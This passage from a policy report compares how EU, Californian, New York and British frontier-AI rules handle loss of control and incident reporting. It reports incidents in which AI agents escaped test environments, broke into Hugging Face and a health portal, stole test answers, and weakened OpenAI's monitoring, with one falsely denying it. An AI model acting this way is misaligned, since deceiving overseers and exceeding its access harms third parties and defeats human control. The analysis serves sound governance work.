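Self-regulation would avoid many of these difficulties if companies kept their promises even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic made one of the clearest promises in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out which safeguards the company needed before its models reached each new level of danger. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

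Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

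The reasoning is plausible, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival without making anyone much safer. But the same reasoning applies to any promise that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, so voluntary commitments are likely to be weakest during a race, when they matter most. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. This view suits chief executives because it excuses them from slowing down alone, but if it is true, it is an argument for rules that bind all the leading companies at once.

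The promise was still useful while it lasted. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like this one helped form the basis for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports and external review, and METR's criticisms in October showed how much outsiders can learn from these. Anthropic had amended the policy three more times by the end of May. Frequent changes make sense in a fast-moving field, but no public body had to approve them.

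President Trump's autumn 2026 AI accord has a similar weakness. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### Why both kinds of rule are needed

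Regulating both a product's maker and its users is normal. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of medicines, where a drug company must prove a product is safe enough to sell and a doctor must still prescribe it appropriately. Aircraft manufacturers, airlines and pilots also have separate duties.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its beds. The hospital cannot inspect the developer's training runs, so the developer should find out whether the agent works around restrictions, contain it during training and report any escape. The hospital should limit what the agent can change. It should also keep enough trained staff to run the wards without the agent, since the developer cannot train the hospital's nurses. Caputo adds that separate frontier rules let sector regulators concentrate on the areas they know best.

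Ritchie and colleagues would give frontier developers three broad duties: safety, security against theft, and openness with regulators and users. An independent regulator would enforce them, and AISI would remain a separate source of expertise. The regulator would also have to pass warnings to sector regulators quickly, because a hospital that hears about an escaped agent nine days late may already have given it access to patient records.

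If Parliament has time for only one new law on loss of control, it should regulate developers. British regulators can already order a hospital or a bank to change how it uses AI, but they have little power over a developer before it releases a model.

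## What European and American frontier rules require and how they have worked

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that imposes duties on frontier developers regardless of how their models are used. The European and Californian laws are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The record is short, because the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules only in August 2026, but it is the best available evidence of how dedicated frontier rules work.

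| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company | Any | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties |
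| Who receives incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reports | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

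### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model above the compute threshold has it, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold but has comparable abilities.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a summary by Nemko Digital. The Act mentions losing control only in its preamble, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers comply. Its safety chapter explicitly requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful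 manipulation. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission listed loss of control among the systemic risks when enforcement was about to begin.

A developer that follows the safety chapter goes through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers and states which tiers it would accept.
2. It evaluates the model, during development as well as shortly before release.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to reduce them before it carries on developing, selling or using the model.
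4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release.
5. It watches for problems afterwards and reports serious incidents.

This resembles self-regulation in that the developer chooses its own tiers, but the duty to reduce systemic risk is in the Act. The AI Office can therefore reject a developer's choice, and a developer cannot drop the duty as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that does not sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

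Signatories must also decide which of their staff are responsible for risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and checking that the arrangement works. The company must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. A manager with clear responsibility might have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about a breach that its security team had already recorded.

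Since August, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has opened a channel for their reports. The protection depends on national employment laws in Europe, so it may do little for an engineer in San Francisco, where much of the work on frontier AI happens.

The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. None of these powers clearly allows it to halt training. An American company could take its model off sale in Europe and keep using it at home to build the next one. The power to require precautions may be more useful. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet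 access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Brookings describes the law as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. The law's compute threshold counts both the initial training run and later training, such as reinforcement learning.

California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the developer must also send the state its assessments of that risk every three months. The law therefore applies to internal deployment much more clearly than the European one. It also forbids a developer to mislead the public about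 catastrophic risks from its models.

SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their frameworks say. They can also change them later, as long as they publish and justify the changes within 30 days. The law would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause if the company explained why.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of model behaviour, including evading the control of the developer or user.

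Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a narrower category than it sounds. An analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly sets out the definition, which covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

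Short summaries can make the reporting duty look broader than it is. A California State Senate press release and the law firm Fisher Phillips both list loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning that someone must be hurt for it to count. Under the definition, a developer could lose control of a model for a week and have nothing to report if nobody was injured and the model had not deceived anyone.

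Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs. Of the provisions in the laws considered so far, it also comes closest to covering the incident in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring and one of them falsely denied it. OpenAI would have to report that incident if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

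SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job involves managing these risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general employment law.

No state official can order a developer to stop training, using or selling a model. The attorney general can sue for penalties, but these are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion a year. Under the European rules, the maximum fine for the same developer would be $1.2 billion.

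### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than SB 53. It would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and aligned most of the definitions with California's.

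New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer concludes that a critical safety incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must also register with the new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay towards its costs. The office can make further rules, so it may become a more active supervisor than any in California, but it has no power to stop a model. The law has no whistleblower section, although New York's employment law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

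### The three laws on the five questions

| Question | EU AI Act | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable duty | Yes for released models, disputed before release | Yes, to publish a framework and follow it, including on internal use | Much the same as California |
| Right to information | Yes, including access to the model, but disputed before release | Only what the law tells developers to report | The same, plus whatever the new office adds |
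| Power to stop | Sales in the EU, but not clearly training or internal use | No | No |
| Expertise | Some, but probably not enough | Little on frontier AI | The office is new |
| Reach abroad | Yes, for models on the EU market | Untested | Untested |

None of the three laws passes the adequacy test during training, because none gives officials a clear power to halt a training run. The EU comes closest to passing at release and after an incident. California does better than Britain during internal deployment because it has an enforceable duty and regular reports. But a California official who read an alarming report could do little except ask questions and pass it on.

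Technical expertise is a weak point for the EU. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. Britain's AISI has the specialists but no powers.

### What the Commission has done since August

The duties had applied to new models for a year before the AI Office could enforce them (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so developers had plenty of warning. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies received them, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative". His firm represents AI developers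 in Europe, so he saw it first-hand, but from the companies' side.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The reporting duty may have encouraged this, but OpenAI also disclosed the breach publicly, so it had little reason to keep it from the office.

The AI Office did less about an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about this and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Soares says the Act required one. Euractiv is more cautious, because the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. No public decision has settled the matter.

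By October the Commission was looking at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). This illustrates what a legal power adds, since AISI could only have asked again.

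According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor, which is directly relevant to loss of control.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, it had not publicly ordered either company to do anything.

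Four months is not long for a regulator, but formal cases can take years. The Commission opened one against the social network X under its online content law in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. A frontier model can be obsolete in less time. The AI Office can require precautions without first imposing a fine. That power matters more for loss of control, but nobody has yet seen how quickly the office can use it.

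In an open letter that Uuk describes, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories urge EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and the computation developers use. The Commission, however, considers the Act strong enough because it can punish companies with large fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

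### Whether the research exemption covers testing

The Commission's biggest legal problem is that the incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market.

Lawyers who think the incidents fall outside the Act can point to several of its provisions. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The duties fall on a "provider", defined as a company that places a model on the market. A separate clause excludes research, testing and development before that point. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) concludes that these definitions leave a structural gap, because the models that escaped were in internal testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, makes a related point to Soares, that the Act is product legislation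 built around the moment when a company puts something on sale.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading also has support in the Act, which requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. A developer can learn this before training ends, which suggests that the Act covers unfinished models. Developers would also find it hard to assess and reduce a model's risks properly if they could start only on the day of release.

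The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes and breaks into another company's computers would probably not meet that definition, because the break-in is neither planned nor what the system is intended to do.

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, the model escapes from a test in March, and the company plans to release it in June. On the Commission's reading, the developer already has duties under the Act in March. But if the escape alarmed the company enough to cancel the release, its lawyers could argue that the Act never applied because the model never reached the market. If that argument succeeded, the Act would not cover models that developers decided not to release because of safety fears.

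Models that a company never releases pose a similar problem. According to the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for the company's next product might well count as essential, while one that only runs experiments might not.

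The Commission may be able to avoid the question in some cases. If a model involved in an incident is already on sale, its developer will find it harder to call it a research prototype. According to The Next Web, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used two models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. The Commission could also argue that a company with released models failed to assess risks properly during its internal research, and Stanciuc reports that officials may take this view. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may fall outside the law.

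Only the EU's courts can settle this, unless legislators rewrite the exemption first. A formal investigation would at least make the Commission commit to a detailed legal argument. Until then, a developer that wants to keep an incident secret has a reasonable basis for thinking it can.

### What counts as a serious incident

Even if the Act applies to a model, its developer has to report only "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition, an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

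- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Many of these terms are vague or undefined, as DLA Piper points out. For example, it is unclear whether stealing test answers from Hugging Face's servers counts as serious harm to property. The definition also refers to an AI system, while the reporting duty for frontier developers concerns models. Because the incident must lead to harm, near misses do not count, even though they are the most useful warnings of a loss of control.

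The Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Its signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Other deadlines range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A developer that has not signed the Code can argue that the Act itself does not require it to report most cyberattacks.

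The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it has published a template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should help a company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies, though its lawyers may still advise waiting.

### The record in California

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and no developer appears to have been penalised under it. Outsiders can see developers' published frameworks but not their reports on internal use, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by 1 January 2027.

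In the Hugging Face breach, an unreleased model escaped a test and attacked another company. California officials decided that the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. They were probably right about the law, since nobody was hurt. The first American law on frontier AI therefore did not require the model's developer to tell the state about the escape or the attack.

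The law has had more influence on what companies promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment in models with strong hacking abilities. The group said OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model but had not put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

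Under SB 53, the attorney general could take this question to court, whereas before it would have been only an argument about whether a company had kept its word. But the company wrote the rule it would be accused of breaking, so it can make the next version vaguer.

### The Medicare breach under each law

The table is based on a hypothetical in which the portal OpenAI's agent broke into on 19 June belonged to a European, Californian or New York health agency, and New York's law had already taken effect. It uses 12 August as the date OpenAI learned of the incident, because the company's security team had recorded it by then. OpenAI actually wrote to Services Australia on 10 September.

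| Law | Would OpenAI have had to report it? | To whom | Deadline | Days before 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act without the Code | Doubtful, because there was no clear serious harm | AI Office | No fixed date | Unclear |
| AI Act with the Code | Probably, if the Act covers the model and the breach was serious | AI Office | 17 August | 24 |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 27 August, if it qualified | 14 |
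| RAISE Act | Probably not | Department of Financial Services | 15 August, if it qualified | 26 |

New York has the shortest deadline for this kind of incident, but it applies only if the incident qualifies. The agent injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The incident is more likely to qualify under the European rules, but it is unclear whether the research exemption covers a model that OpenAI intended only for internal use, and whether a breach that took no personal data counts as serious.

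None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The reporting duties also do not require the developer to tell the victim, so the agency with the vulnerable portal would have had to wait for the AI Office or a state official to pass on the warning. Australia's nine days of confusion suggest that this could be slow.

After receiving a report, the AI Office could at least have demanded OpenAI's records and required it to take precautions, though the same dispute about the exemption would have applied. The American offices could only have kept the report on file.

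GovAI's proposals would close most of these gaps. Developers would have to keep the relevant data and report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Better ways to trace an agent to its developer would also have helped Hugging Face. GovAI also wants to test a safe harbour that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. With these changes, the Medicare breach would clearly have been reportable.

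Some of this may be easier to legislate than it sounds. According to Huxiu, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act already lists development among the activities that bring a company under its rules, and it relies partly on yearly third-party audits.

### Congress and the threat to state laws

Congress could strengthen these state laws, replace them, or override them without replacing them. No federal law places similar duties on frontier developers. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose such incidents, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. A White House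 statement does not create a legal duty by itself, so a developer that failed to disclose an incident would mainly risk angering the president.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than SB 53. Developers would have to put their most advanced systems through an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and could not release a system unless they took part. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill lists loss of control among the risks to evaluate, including cases where a system subverts oversight or tries to avoid shutdown. It would give the federal government strong powers when a developer releases a model, but weaker ones over a model that is never released.

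On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

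Even so, this would be more power to stop a model than California or New York has. Involving a court makes sense because a mistaken order could cost a company billions. But the standard would be much easier to meet for some dangers than for others. A prosecutor might be able to show that a model was about to help someone build a weapon. For loss of control, the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was close, when even the experts who test these models are unsure how great the risk is. Gathering enough evidence to convince a judge might take so long that the order came too late.

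Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Congress considered a similar measure in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a judge strikes it down.

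The companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law. A frontier model is the same in California and Illinois, and 50 different sets of tests would waste safety staff's time. The argument is weaker while the state laws are as similar as California's and New York's. It also supports replacing state laws with a federal one, which is different from overriding them on the promise of a later replacement.

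The politics may be changing. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. A stronger bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, California would lose the reports it receives on how developers use their models internally, and no federal law would give Washington the same information.

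## Whether one country can bind companies based elsewhere

Labour promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, softened this to an intention to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said a bill would follow within a year. It would have turned developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and made AISI more independent of ministers.

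President Trump took office in January 2025 wanting fewer rules on AI. The next month, the Guardian reported that British ministers were delaying their bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. By June they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which artists and AI companies had been fighting over for months. Compulsory testing now had to wait until that much harder dispute was settled. Kyle moved to another department that September, and neither version of the bill had appeared a year later.

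By autumn 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, was suggesting that Britain did not need a new law. He said the country had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, an AI specialist at the law firm CMS, thought the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. In any case, a British ban would do little to protect Britain from a superintelligence built abroad.

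### Reynolds's argument

On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing of advanced models before release, including models with downloadable weights. She said that the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI while AISI gets £80 million, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The next day, in a BBC interview, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (quoted in Constantin (2026), *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, a Press Association report by Corbett (2026), quotes him as saying that making the risks disappear is "not as easy" as passing a law.

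Reynolds has a better case than these short quotations suggest. Britain accounts for about 3% of the world economy and the European Union for about a sixth. A developer that accepts EU rules to keep a sixth of its potential market might not accept British rules to keep 3%. If it withheld a new model from Britain, British hospitals and banks would have to defend themselves with older models while attackers elsewhere used the latest one. The developer would still train the model and sell it elsewhere, so the risk of losing control of it would be much the same.

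A law meant to inform the British government about frontier models could also reduce what it knows. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. Much of what ministers know about frontier models comes from that access, including the evidence behind AISI's November letter.

The American government might retaliate even if the companies did not. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. British ministers must take that threat seriously because much of the country's computing depends on American chips.

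But Reynolds did not distinguish between a law to slow down AI development abroad and a law on what can be sold in Britain. Britain cannot slow down development in California. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Those terms could include a duty to have a model tested before sale, like the conditions on cars and medicines. Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, but California, a US state, has passed a law on frontier AI. Unlike Britain, though, California is home to most of the leading American developers.

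Holding back from legislation has not guaranteed access either. In July 2026 the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. Its evidence included American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Britain had no frontier law for Washington to object to. The committee thought British scientists could lose access "at a whim" (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026)), and researchers gave MPs a similar warning that week (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)). The American restrictions make Reynolds's fear more realistic but his remedy less convincing.

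### What companies have done when they disliked a rule

Technology companies have often delayed or limited products because of regulation. The table lists some of the clearer cases.

| Product | Rule | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection order | Blocked Italian users | Returned after about four weeks with new privacy and age controls |
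| Google's Bard chatbot in the EU, 2023 | Data protection | Left the EU out of a launch in 180 countries | Launched there two months later |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU, 2024 | Competition law | Held it back | Launched there about five months after the United States |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 | EU rules that Meta called unpredictable | Excluded EU users from the licence | Did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025 |
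| Apple's strongest iCloud encryption in Britain, 2025 | Secret order under surveillance law | Stopped offering it in Britain | American officials pressed Britain to drop the order |

Companies have also threatened to leave and then stayed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, as did Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused to sign but did not pull out of Europe.

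Most of the delays lasted weeks or months. The two longer refusals were over rules that affected central parts of the product. Apple would have had to weaken its encryption, and Meta was worried about the data it trained on. A testing duty would not require a developer to change anything unless the tests found a problem. None of the five cases was about safety testing, though, so they are indirect evidence. They also leave out products that a company quietly decided never to launch.

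GovAI counted less selectively and found that 11% of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU, so even there about nine in ten seem to arrive on time.

A company might still leave a small market to discourage bigger ones from adopting the same rules. Meta has blocked news on its platforms in Canada since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a Canadian law, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year under the same law. A developer that earned $40 billion a year, 3% of it from Britain, would lose $1.2 billion a year by leaving. That is a lot to lose to avoid a few weeks of testing, but it might be worth it to stop 20 other countries from each requiring their own tests.

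Britain could make its duty easy for developers to accept by asking for little beyond what the EU already requires. For example, developers could send the British government a copy of the safety report they already give the EU's AI Office.

### Compliance, delay or withdrawal

Suppose Parliament required any developer selling a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it for 30 days before release.

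If the developers complied, AISI would have a legal right to test models, which it now does only with their consent. If it found a fault, the developer would probably fix the model for everyone, so other countries would benefit too. The economic cost would be small, particularly if AISI tested while the developer was finishing its own tests. But the duty would take effect too late to help during training or internal deployment.

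Developers might become more guarded with AISI, though less so if a separate body enforced the law. They could still show AISI more than the law required.

If developers delayed releases in Britain, British users would have to keep using the previous models for a while. At the pace METR measured, models released three months later can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. The gap would matter most in cybersecurity, so the law could let developers supply new models to approved defenders, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, before testing had finished.

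The economic cost depends on how many releases came late. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, using OECD estimates, says AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output. If all of that gain arrived three months late, output would be up to £9.5 billion a year lower. But if a British law delayed only an extra 4% of releases, the difference between the EU and Britain in GovAI's figures, the cost would be nearer £400 million. Even this may be too high, because businesses take much longer than three months to make good use of a new model.

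If AI companies withdrew from Britain, both its economy and its safety would suffer. Britain could lose up to £38 billion of growth in the first year, as well as some of the benefit it already gets from AI. AISI might lose its access to the companies' models. Many businesses would turn to freely downloadable models, often Chinese ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A model that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco could still reach British computers as easily as before.

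Even a small chance of withdrawal can affect the decision. The illustrative rule considered earlier cost £2 billion over ten years and broke even if the probability of catastrophe was 1%. Losing access for a year would cost £38 billion, so a 5% chance of it would add £1.9 billion to the rule's expected cost. The rule would then break even at a probability of catastrophe of almost 2%. Someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate of 5% for that probability would still support the rule, but a sceptic would have another reason to oppose it. The past cases suggest that complete withdrawal over a modest testing duty is unlikely, though nobody can say whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

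Reynolds's argument is therefore strong against a law that imposes an expensive British approval process, but much weaker against one that requires incident reports and access for testing. If the worry is that Britain would lose access to new models, ministers could start with incident reports, which do not delay a release.

### What British law cannot do

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency sued a London company for copying its pictures to train an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and it dropped that part of its claim. Although the company was British, its training was beyond the reach of the British law that Narayan described as a ban.

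Parliament can sometimes bind companies based abroad by attaching duties to their business in Britain. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a foreign company that does part of its business in Britain can be liable for failing to prevent bribery anywhere in the world. Airbus, which has its headquarters in France, agreed in 2020 to pay Britain €991 million over bribery in five other countries. British medicines inspectors also visit factories abroad whose owners want to supply British patients. A law on frontier AI could likewise require developers that sell in Britain to report serious incidents wherever they happen, including during training.

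Enforcement would depend on the company having something to lose in Britain. Airbus, which builds wings there, cooperated. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind is based there, so Reynolds was wrong to imply that Britain would have no one to regulate. But British officials could not shut down a training run in a Texas data centre. If the developer refused to stop, Britain could only fine it or ban its products.

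Models with downloadable weights are harder to regulate because their developers, such as a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights on a foreign website, may have no British sales to protect. Parliament could stop British cloud companies from hosting untested models and tell public bodies not to use them. These rules would affect a hospital or a bank, but not a criminal or hobbyist with enough computers to run the model themselves. Metreweli's proposal to test such models before release would have to bind the laboratories that publish them, which for most of these models would require China's agreement.

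### The Manchester Compact

The government's answer is to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, for 2027. Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office lists:

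- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third match gaps that the Commons committee found in British law. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also said people at the leading companies had told him intervention was needed. If they meant it, they are less likely to leave Britain over a modest law than Reynolds fears.

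The first guardrail is an aim that nobody yet knows how to achieve, so a government could sign up to it without knowing what its developers would have to do differently. AISI plans to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those will be a better guide to whether the compact could work.

The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, and Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both. Other groups are easier to organise but leave China out. Canada's AI minister has discussed a new safety organisation with the G7, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Britain chairs an international network of bodies that test advanced AI. Lord Wood of Anfield, speaking for the Foreign Office, told the Lords that its members include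 the United States, the EU and France.

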